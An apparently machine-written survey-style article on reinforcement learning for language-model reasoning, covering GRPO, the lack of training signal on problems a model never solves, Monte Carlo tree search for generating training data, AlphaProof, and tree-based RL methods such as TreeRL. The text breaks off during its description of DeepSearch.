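# Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning with tree search and off-policy data

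## Reinforcement learning from checkable answers, and where it stalls

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers trains language models to reason. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a parameter update makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that this procedure alone raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

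The method compares attempts with each other, so the model can't learn from a problem it always gets wrong. To get around this, researchers have mainly tried searching more cleverly for a correct attempt and training on text that the current model did not write.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the problem and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, meaning the rule that gives each action its probability. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy, unlike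 in robotics, where the surroundings can also change unpredictably.

A trace, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a problem, from the first reasoning token to the final answer. A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed check computes for a trace, typically 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the check can run the code against tests. Math problems need some preparation because the same answer can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer became an integer. For example, a problem with the answer $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ would ask for $a+b+c$ instead. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 problems.

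An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. Process rewards give finer guidance but require some way of judging a step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning and used only fixed rules to assign rewards, one for a correct answer and another for following the required format.

### From rewards to an update

Training should raise the expected reward, the average score over problems and over the traces the model writes for them. The checker program isn't differentiable, but it doesn't need to be, because changing the model's parameters changes only the probability of each trace, not its score. The gradient of a probability $\pi$ (the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest) equals $\pi \nabla \log \pi$. The gradient of the expected reward, called the policy gradient, is therefore the average, over traces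 sampled from the model, of the reward times the gradient of the trace's log-probability. It can be estimated from sampled traces and their scores alone.

The raw estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the direction of the update on average. Earlier systems trained a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper scheme, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ traces for the same problem and uses their average reward. In its simplest form the update for a problem $x$ is

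$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}\right), \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of trace $i$, and $r_i$ is that trace's reward. The advantage $A_i$ is how much better the trace scored than its group. Training raises the probability of every token in a trace if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. With an outcome reward, every token in a trace has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

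The formula assumes on-policy data, meaning traces sampled from the current model. The full GRPO objective also contains importance ratios and clipping, which correct for traces sampled from a slightly different version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* points out that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token, has the gradient above with a weight of 1 on every token.

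Suppose a model writes eight traces and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct trace has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. GRPO as first published also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which makes the advantages 1.73 and −0.58. This division matters most for rare successes. If only one trace in eight is correct, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) shows that a correct trace's advantage after the division grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, and leaves the division out for that reason.

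### Eight failures, no update

If none of the eight traces is correct, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the update is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation can't help, since that is zero too. The update is also zero when all eight are correct, but then the model has little left to learn.

For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ traces is useless if all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all traces in a group of eight fail 99.2% of the time. Sampling 64 traces takes eight times the compute and still leaves a 93.8% chance that all fail. Many versions of the objective keep the model near its starting point by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On a useless group, only this penalty remains. *Mechanistically Interpreting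 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this effect on 190 problems that a small mathematics model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update.

Such groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 37,970 mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. For 51.4% of the problems, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at failures. Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced at least one correct trace on fewer than half the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, even with 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. A stronger model would solve more of these problems and reach its limit on harder ones.

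One response is to skip updates on these groups. *DAPO* keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results, and adding this step raised its AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. Koyluoglu predicts which problems will give mixed results before generating any traces, and matches *DAPO*'s accuracy with about half as many. Both methods save computation, but neither produces a gradient on a problem with a success rate of zero. *DAPO*'s filter therefore discards the hard problems that one might most want the model to learn.

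### Why simple remedies fell short

Qu and colleagues tested whether modest changes to training could get a model to start learning on hard problems. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct.

They first tried an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and rewarding high entropy should make the model try more alternatives. But the added randomness at each token did not lead to better reasoning. Entropy rose sharply early on and never came back down, while the share of problems with at least one success in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training.

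The next experiment loosened the clipping, which limits how much credit an update can get for raising a token's probability. *DAPO* had relaxed the upper limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and this had helped on ordinary problems. On the hard set, looser clipping again raised entropy and solved no more problems than the bonus did. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that a rare correct trace contains many low-probability tokens, and one or a few gradient steps cannot make the whole trace probable. The update takes probability away from the tokens the model used to favour without managing to fit the new ones, which leaves a flatter, more random distribution, and this effect compounds over many steps.

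The third change was to train for pass@k, so that the model is rewarded for a group of traces containing at least one success. If each trace solves a problem with probability $p$, pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is zero when $p$ is zero. The version used also gives wrong traces some credit when another trace in the group succeeds. With eight traces, two correct, and $k=4$, a correct trace gets a weight of 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.36, where the usual objective would give the wrong one nothing. This preserves variety on problems the model can already solve. When no trace is correct, all the weights are zero, so the problem still provides no training signal. Raising $k$ made results on the hard set steadily worse.

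The remaining option was to add easier problems, since skills learned on them might carry over to hard ones. In one run, Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. In another, they mixed the hard problems with about 1,000 easy ones.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 (%) | Hard set, pass@16 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 |
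| 256 hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 |
| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 |
| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 |

The starting model's score on the hard set is low but not zero, which was enough for training on the hard problems alone to raise it to 13.55%. So training can still make progress, at least on problems just beyond the model's reach. Adding easy problems made the score on the hard ones rise faster at first but plateau early. It also produced much better scores on AIME 2025, so whether the mixture counts as a failure depends on what one wants from the model. If the larger mixtures gave each hard problem fewer attempts, that could explain part of the drop on the hard set.

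A cleaner experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. When the two were unrelated, the model mastered the easy problem quickly but took far longer to solve the hard one than it did without the easy problem. An equally easy but closely related problem interfered much less.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described for reinforcement learning generally in *Ray Interference*. In their simplest example, a tiny model must learn the right action in each of two situations, but the two require opposite changes to a shared parameter. The strength of the learning signal for a situation with success rate $J$ is proportional to $J(1-J)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0099 at 1%. A half-learned situation therefore has a signal about 25 times as strong as one at 1%, and learning it can make the model worse at the other.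 Once the model has learned the first situation, that signal fades while the signal for the second is still tiny, so progress stalls for a long time.

The factor $J$ appears because the learner generates its own data, so a learner that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. When a teacher supplies the correct action, the signal is proportional to $1-J$ instead, so it is strongest where performance is worst, and the plateaus disappear. They also disappear when a uniformly random policy chooses the actions. These results come from a toy problem with two actions, which is much simpler than a language model. The evidence that the same mechanism operates in Qwen3-4B-Instruct is that its learning curves resemble those of the toy problem.

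Training on easier problems can help a model learn a hard one when both require the same procedure. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked it to find the route from the centre to a given tip. The model never succeeded, and ordinary training did not help. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data let the model learn the hard puzzle with no change to the algorithm. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and stop. Graphs with branches of only two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single entry. The useful examples required systematic exploration with backtracking, as the hard puzzle did. Two arbitrary competition problems may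 have no such procedure in common, which would reconcile this result with Qu and colleagues' finding. Including every available difficulty also worked on the puzzle, so the researchers did not need to identify the right one in advance.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps on the same puzzle. One method samples continuations from just before and just after a step and compares how often they succeed. If every continuation fails, both success rates are zero and the step earns no reward, so this dense reward gives no more signal than the outcome reward. When a more capable model wrote the continuations, 50–60% of steps received non-zero scores. The model being trained still failed, and often degenerated into repeating characters, perhaps because steps that suited the stronger model were of little use to the weaker one.

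### Two different shortages

Tree search can help when the model is able to solve a problem but seldom does. It branches from partial solutions and explores further where continuations look promising, instead of writing eight attempts from scratch. With the same number of tokens, it may find a correct trace that independent sampling would miss, and comparing branches shows which steps made the difference. But the model, or some version of it, still has to propose every step. If no branch reaches a correct answer, checking answers can't guide the search.

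Off-policy data, meaning text from any source other than the current model, addresses a shortage of text worth learning from. For problems beyond the model's reach, it can come from a stronger model or a human solution. It can also be the model's own earlier traces, which would otherwise be discarded after a single use. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds one correct trace from a stronger model to seven of the model's own in each group. If all seven fail, the mean reward is 0.125 instead of 0 and the outside trace has an advantage of 0.875, so the problem still produces a gradient.

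## Tree search as a source of training data

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores a tree of choices too large to search fully, using statistics on the branches it has tried to choose where to look next. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go, where it later became a core part of AlphaGo. In the language-model version, which has no opponent, each node is the problem plus the reasoning written so far, and each branch adds one reasoning step, typically a sentence or a few.

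A search can improve a single answer without changing the model, but then every new problem needs a new search. Alternatively, the model can be trained on the solutions the search finds, so that it later produces similar ones without searching.

### One round of the search

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied MCTS to reasoning steps at answer time. The search repeats four stages until it runs out of budget:

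1. Selection: start at the root and repeatedly pick a child node, using the rule below, until reaching a node that has no children yet.
2. Expansion: sample several candidate next steps from the language model and add each one as a child.
3. Simulation: let the model continue from a new child to a final answer.
4. Backup: score the result and update the visit count and average value of every node on the path back to the root.

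A verifiable reward can serve as the score when one is available. Hao and colleagues had no such check at answer time, so they used signals such as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a step was correct. With their search, LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, averaged a 64% success rate on puzzles about restacking blocks, while ordinary step-by-step prompting failed almost completely.

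Selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the search has barely tried. The standard rule, Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees (UCT), picks the step $a$ that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found after taking step $a$ from node $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that branch. The second term is large for rarely visited branches, and $w$ sets its weight.

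Suppose a node has 20 visits. Branch A has 16 visits and an average value of 0.60, while branch B has 4 visits and an average of 0.50. With $w=1$, A scores 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03 and B scores 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the search tries B despite its lower average. If that attempt succeeds, B's average rises to 0.60. With $w=0.2$, A would have scored higher, 0.69 to 0.67.

UCT ignores what the language model thinks of each step. A variant called PUCT multiplies the exploration term by the model's own probability $p(a\mid s)$ for the step:

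$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a\mid s)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, then with $c=1$ A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.59, so the search stays with A. With equal probabilities it would have chosen B. The weighting saves effort when the model gives good steps high probability, but it delays the discovery of correct steps that the model rarely writes, which are typical of the hard problems in the previous section. If the averages in this example stayed fixed, the search would not return to B until the node had about 96 visits. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a later survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives 16 to 128 simulations as the typical range for a whole mathematics problem.

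### Why training on search results can help

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, used search to train its neural network. The network outputs a policy, which proposes moves, and a value, which predicts who will win. The search uses both to look many moves ahead, and usually chooses a better move than the policy would alone. Training then adjusts the policy towards the search's choice and the value towards the actual result of the game.

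For example, the policy might give two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the search, after looking ahead, makes 30 visits to the first and 70 to the second. Training moves the policy towards 0.3 and 0.7. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions. This is why researchers call MCTS a policy improvement operator. The improvement depends on the search being better than the policy. If its value estimates are poor, it may concentrate visits on bad moves, and training will teach the policy to make them.

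### Fine-tuning on the paths found

The simplest way to apply this idea to language models is to fine-tune on the correct solutions in the tree. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, did this with a second model that scores partial solutions and guides the search. They were concerned that ordinary self-training, which samples many solutions and trains on those with correct answers, includes some that reach the right answer through wrong or useless steps.

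Their scoring model learns from the search tree itself, with no human labels for individual steps. A step counts as correct if some path through it reaches the right answer. The target value $v_k$ after step $k$ starts from $v_0=0$ and changes by

$$w_k = \pm\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1},$$

with a plus sign for a correct step and a minus sign for a wrong one, and never falls below zero. Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. In a correct three-step solution, the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. If the second step is wrong, $m_k$ keeps its previous value of 2 and the target falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The score therefore reflects progress as well as correctness.

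In each round of training, the current language model and scoring model search for solutions to a set of problems. The language model then trains on the solutions with correct final answers, and the scoring model trains on values from the search trees. The language model's data is still filtered by final answer, so the step scores improve that data only by changing which paths the search explores.

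Zhang and colleagues reported that their search was more accurate than picking the best of several independent samples with the same search budget. Over several rounds, their training also improved three language models by more than ReST-EM, which trains on correct samples without a tree search. The second comparison is more relevant here because it tests whether search produces better training data than sampling.

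rStar-Math, which Guan and colleagues published in 2025, also alternates between search and training, using small language models on mathematics. The 2026 survey groups it with Zhang and colleagues' method because both build trees of reasoning steps and rely on a learned scorer.

### Preference pairs between sibling steps

Fine-tuning on successful paths discards the rest of the tree. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) also used the failed branches. At each depth of the tree, they took one node's children and paired the highest-value step against the lowest. Both steps continue the same text, so the comparison isolates a single decision. The values combined the correctness of final answers with the model's own judgement of each step.

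They trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred step $y_w$ and a rejected step $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference restrains the update. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred step more likely relative to the rejected one. Since search values are noisy, Xie and colleagues softened each label according to visit counts. If the preferred step had nine visits and the rejected one had one, they treated the label as 90% reliable. With equal visits, the pair expressed no preference.

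After each round they searched again with the updated model. They argue on theoretical grounds that a fixed dataset may never contain a mistake that the current model has started to make often, so no pair would train the model to avoid it. Fresh samples from the current model would expose the mistake.

Xie and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and raised its accuracy from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH (competition problems) and from 60.6% to 76.4% on ARC-C (science questions). These gains are measured against the model before the extra training, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the tree search. On MATH, where the starting model was weak, Xie and colleagues also added the reference solution's steps to the training data. Search alone apparently did not find enough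 good steps there.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described much larger gains from reinforcement learning on complete, independently sampled traces. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on text generated by the finished system, scored 83.9% on a 500-problem version of MATH. The base models differ too much for a fair comparison with Xie and colleagues' result, but the simpler method clearly achieved much more without tree search.

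### AlphaProof

The strongest evidence that the AlphaZero loop can work for mathematical reasoning comes from formal proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. Lean is a language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step. A user builds a proof by entering short commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved.

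AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network takes the current state of the proof as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A PUCT search then tries the proposed tactics in Lean, discarding those that fail and merging those that lead to the same state. When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, all of them need proofs, so the search works first on the part that looks hardest.

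The training data came from about 1 million problems in ordinary language, which another model translated into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but even an inaccurate one is a precise statement that may be provable or disprovable. For each attempt, AlphaProof chose at random whether to prove or disprove the statement. The network trained only on successful proofs and disproofs, learning to predict each tactic they used. After each failed attempt, the system gave the statement a larger search budget, up to a limit, to get results on harder statements.

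The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation work took about 100,000 more. As training went on, AlphaProof needed much less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. The AlphaZero idea predicts this improvement, but the result doesn't show how much of it came from search and how much from the exact checker and the enormous problem set.

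For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained at test time. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simplifications and generalizations, and AlphaProof ran its whole training loop on them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three test sets, with geometry excluded from the IMO set.

| Computation per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
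|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

On the IMO problems, 360 times more search raised the solve rate by about 10 percentage points. Training on variants of the problems added another 15, which suggests that some problems required a better policy, not just a longer search. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each, after human experts had translated them into Lean. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level.

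Several of AlphaProof's advantages have no direct equivalent in ordinary text. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, whereas a wrong sentence in an English solution may go unnoticed until the final answer, or entirely if two errors cancel out. A program also can't reliably merge two differently worded paragraphs that express the same idea, so searching over text repeats much of the work that a search over formal proofs avoids. A false statement in Lean still yields training data if the system disproves it, while a failed answer to an ordinary problem usually proves nothing useful.

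### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an early attempt, later abandoned, to apply the AlphaZero approach to ordinary text. The team prompted its model to mark separate reasoning steps, searched over them with a pre-trained value model, then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

They gave two reasons for its failure to scale. First, the search space is far larger than in chess. They limited how far each node could be extended, but this could trap the search in a poor local solution. Second, the value model guides every step of the search and is hard to train. If it doesn't improve, the search doesn't produce better data, and the cycle stalls. They published no accuracy figures for these experiments and said the failure did not show that the approach could never work. They also reported that MCTS could improve answers when paired with a value model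 trained in advance, so their negative finding concerns repeated self-improvement.

The first reason is true but not decisive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token step has $10^{100}$ possible versions, while a typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves. But the search only has to consider a handful of plausible steps sampled from the language model. AlphaProof searches this way over tactics, which are also open-ended text.

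Sampling creates a different problem, since the search can't choose a step that the model hasn't proposed. If the model writes the necessary step 10% of the time, four samples will miss it 66% of the time. AlphaProof reduces this problem by sampling more tactics at nodes that the search visits often. With 20 samples, the chance of missing the step falls to 12%. This works for somewhat unlikely steps, but a step with a probability of one in a million would take a million samples on average to appear.

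The second reason is more important. During training, the correct answer is known, so a search can score a partial solution without a learned value model by completing it several times and counting the successes. This uses many tokens, and it fails on the problems where help is most needed. If only 2% of continuations succeed, five attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so a promising step usually gets the same score as a hopeless one. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph puzzle was the extreme case, in which every continuation failed. A learned value model takes less compute, but it can score bad steps too highly, and a search will then favor those steps. A later section on rewards covers this problem.

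Wei and colleagues reach a similar view in their 2026 survey. They report that search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming, and that more search can lower accuracy when the scorer is poor. In the favourable cases, they cite typical gains of 10–40% over a model that writes a single answer. That is a weak baseline, because search uses many times the computation.

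### Search against sampling with the same number of tokens

A stricter test gives search and independent sampling the same token budget. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) did this in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens per problem. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to score partial solutions. They also tested a budget-guided version of MCTS that explores widely at first and shifts towards finishing promising solutions as tokens run out. It multiplies the exploration term by the fraction of the budget remaining and adds a growing bonus for depth. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three budgets.

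| Model and test | Independent sampling | Standard MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hardest MATH500 problems | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest MATH500 problems | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, hardest MATH500 problems | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

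Standard MCTS did worse than independent sampling in five of the six comparisons, usually by a small margin. The budget-guided version did better in all six, but the AIME set has only 60 problems, so a difference of 2 points is about one problem. The scoring model's output was close to binary, which helped the search avoid bad steps but helped little in choosing among good ones. The token count leaves out the scoring model's computation, and tree search calls that model at every step, while sampling needs it only for complete answers.

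On university physics problems, where no suitable scorer existed, Miyamoto and colleagues scored each partial solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer. Standard MCTS then reached 23.7%, against 14.7% for sampling, with Qwen2.5-7B, and 32.6% against 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. This supports the view that the quality of the value estimates limits search. However, the search used the correct answers and sampling did not, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods at answer time. The budget also counted only new steps in the tree, so it appears to have excluded the five completions per node. Using the reference answer is legitimate when producing training data, but the completions still require compute.

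Tree search suffers especially from a very small token budget. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested an MCTS method on MATH500 with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With 3,000 tokens, the smaller model reached a final answer, right or wrong, on only 29% of problems and the larger on 26%. With 10,000 tokens, they did so on 71% and 69%. The search had spent much of the smaller budget on partial solutions before its statistics were reliable enough to guide it. Another method, which merged similar branches, reached answers sooner, but it could run out of branches to explore and then gained nothing from extra tokens.

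For training data, the number of correct solutions matters as well as final accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B on AIME and 30,000 tokens per problem, Miyamoto and colleagues counted about 48 correct answers from independent sampling, 144 from standard MCTS and 414 from the budget-guided version. The last figure overstates the variety of the data because their search could resume from a finished answer by asking the model to think again, so one correct path could produce many correct nodes. Final accuracy was only 10.6%, about six problems out of 60, which suggests that most of the 414 came from a few problems. That limits their value for training, since a model gains more from a first correct solution to a problem it is stuck on than from fifty more to a problem it can already solve.

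These experiments also used models that write fairly short solutions. Miyamoto and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used much of the token budget. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on competition problems, so 30,000 tokens would allow about three attempts and leave little room for a tree search. Reasoning models also learn through ordinary reinforcement learning to backtrack and try alternatives within a single trace. This weakens the case for an external search, though the model still has to find a first success. Later work such as *DeepSearch* (2025) uses MCTS within reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the tree supplies traces during training.

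## Tree search inside the training loop

The systems in the previous section mostly searched first and then trained on the results. Since 2025, several groups have made tree search part of ordinary reinforcement learning. In each training step, the current model generates a small tree of traces for a problem, where GRPO would sample a group of independent traces. A checker scores the final answers, and the model is updated immediately.

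Traces that share a beginning take fewer tokens to generate, so the same token budget yields more of them. Because they differ only after a known point, comparing their results also shows which part of a trace mattered, without a trained step scorer.

### More traces and finer credit

Suppose the model writes a complete trace, then twice returns to a random point in it and writes a new ending. Each new ending is half a trace long on average, so the three traces take as many tokens as two sampled independently. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculated that one round of such branching yields between 1.33 and 2 times as many traces as independent sampling for the same number of tokens. They assumed that all traces have the same length and that every branching point is equally likely.

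The software that runs the model can also store the model's computations for text that branches share and reuse them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes TreePO, a method built around this reuse. TreePO grows the tree in segments of limited length, samples several continuations at the end of each segment, and computes an advantage at every branching depth.

The extra traces vary less than independent ones. If the shared opening contains a fatal mistake, every trace that continues from it will probably fail.

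A tree makes it possible to assign credit more finely than GRPO, which gives a whole trace a single advantage. A step's value can be the share of traces passing through it that end in a correct answer, and a good step raises this share. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) uses the simplest form of this idea. The model writes several answers after each block of reasoning, and the block is scored by their combined results.

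### TreeRL

Hou and colleagues start with six independent traces per problem. In each trace, they find the two tokens where the model was least certain and sample two new endings from each of those points. Each original trace becomes a tree with five leaves (complete traces), for a total of 30 per problem. They exclude tokens near the end, where a new branch would only restate the answer.

They call their measure of uncertainty entropy, but their formula gives surprisal, the negative log-probability of the token the model sampled. A token with a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0 and one with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. The most frequent branching points include mathematical symbols and words such as "Since", "But" and "wait", where an argument can change direction.

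The credit for a step $s$ combines two comparisons. The global advantage is the step's value $V(s)$ minus the value of the root, which is the share of correct answers in all the traces for the problem. The local advantage is $V(s)$ minus the value of the parent step $p(s)$. With $|L(s)|$ as the number of leaves below the step, the credit is

$$R(s)=\frac{\big[V(s)-V(\text{root})\big]+\big[V(s)-V(p(s))\big]}{\sqrt{|L(s)|}}.$$

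A shared step appears in several traces, so without the division it would count once for each. With the division, a step with four leaves counts twice as much as a step with one, instead of four times as much.

Suppose a problem has six traces. Four begin with branch A, and three of those are correct. The other two begin with branch B, and both are wrong. The root value is therefore 3/6, or 0.5. Branch A then splits into steps A1 and A2, with two leaves each.

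| Step | Correct leaves | Global advantage | Local advantage | Credit after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A1 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| A2 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| B | 0 of 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.71 |

The simplest form of GRPO would give every token in the one wrong trace through A and A2 an advantage of −0.5. TreeRL instead makes the opening more likely (0.25), since it usually led to a correct answer, makes A2 slightly less likely (−0.18), and gives the largest penalty to the ending that failed (−1).

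Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with reinforcement learning on 16 independent traces per problem, which needed roughly as many generated tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Independent traces | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
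| R1-distilled Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

In a separate test with the 14-billion-parameter model, the 30 tree traces took about 22,300 tokens per problem and the 16 independent ones about 19,900. The tree contained at least one correct answer for 56.9% of problems, compared with 52.4% for independent sampling. With about four times the budget, the tree used slightly fewer tokens than independent sampling and still led, 71.0% to 67.4%. Branching at random points gave 54.8% at the smaller budget and 70.0% at the larger one, so most of the benefit at the larger budget came from branching itself rather than from the choice of where to branch. Tree generation took about twice as long as independent sampling because the new branches had to wait for the first traces to finish.

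TreeRL also trained on 30 traces per problem while the baseline trained on 16, so each update required more computation. When Hou and colleagues trained the 14B model on only 16 of the tree's traces, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points to 41.3%, slightly below the baseline's 41.6%. The improvement therefore depended on the extra traces. Finer credit alone was not enough to beat the baseline, perhaps because 16 traces from a tree overlap more than 16 independent ones. The credit rule did help when all 30 traces were used, since accuracy fell by 1.3 points without the local advantage and by 1.9 without the square root.

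Papers on other methods of this kind report gains of similar size and shorter answers. *TreeRPO* (2025), which derives step rewards by comparing sibling steps, beat GRPO by 2.9 points on four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 18.1% fewer tokens. With *TreeAdv* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 61.99% on olympiad-level problems, compared with 60.55% with GRPO, and its average solution was 12,073 tokens long instead of 15,693. Assigning credit to each step could explain the shorter answers, because steps that don't improve the chance of success no longer receive the full reward for a correct trace.

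### DeepSearch

TreeRL builds a small tree of the same size for every problem. *DeepSearch* runs a full Monte Carlo tree search, but only on problems the model can't otherwise solve. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Before each phase of training, the model attempts every problem four times, and only problems with a success rate below 25%, meaning all four attempts failed, stay in the training set. This restriction is necessary because the search is slow, and one tree took about 18 minutes on very hard problems.

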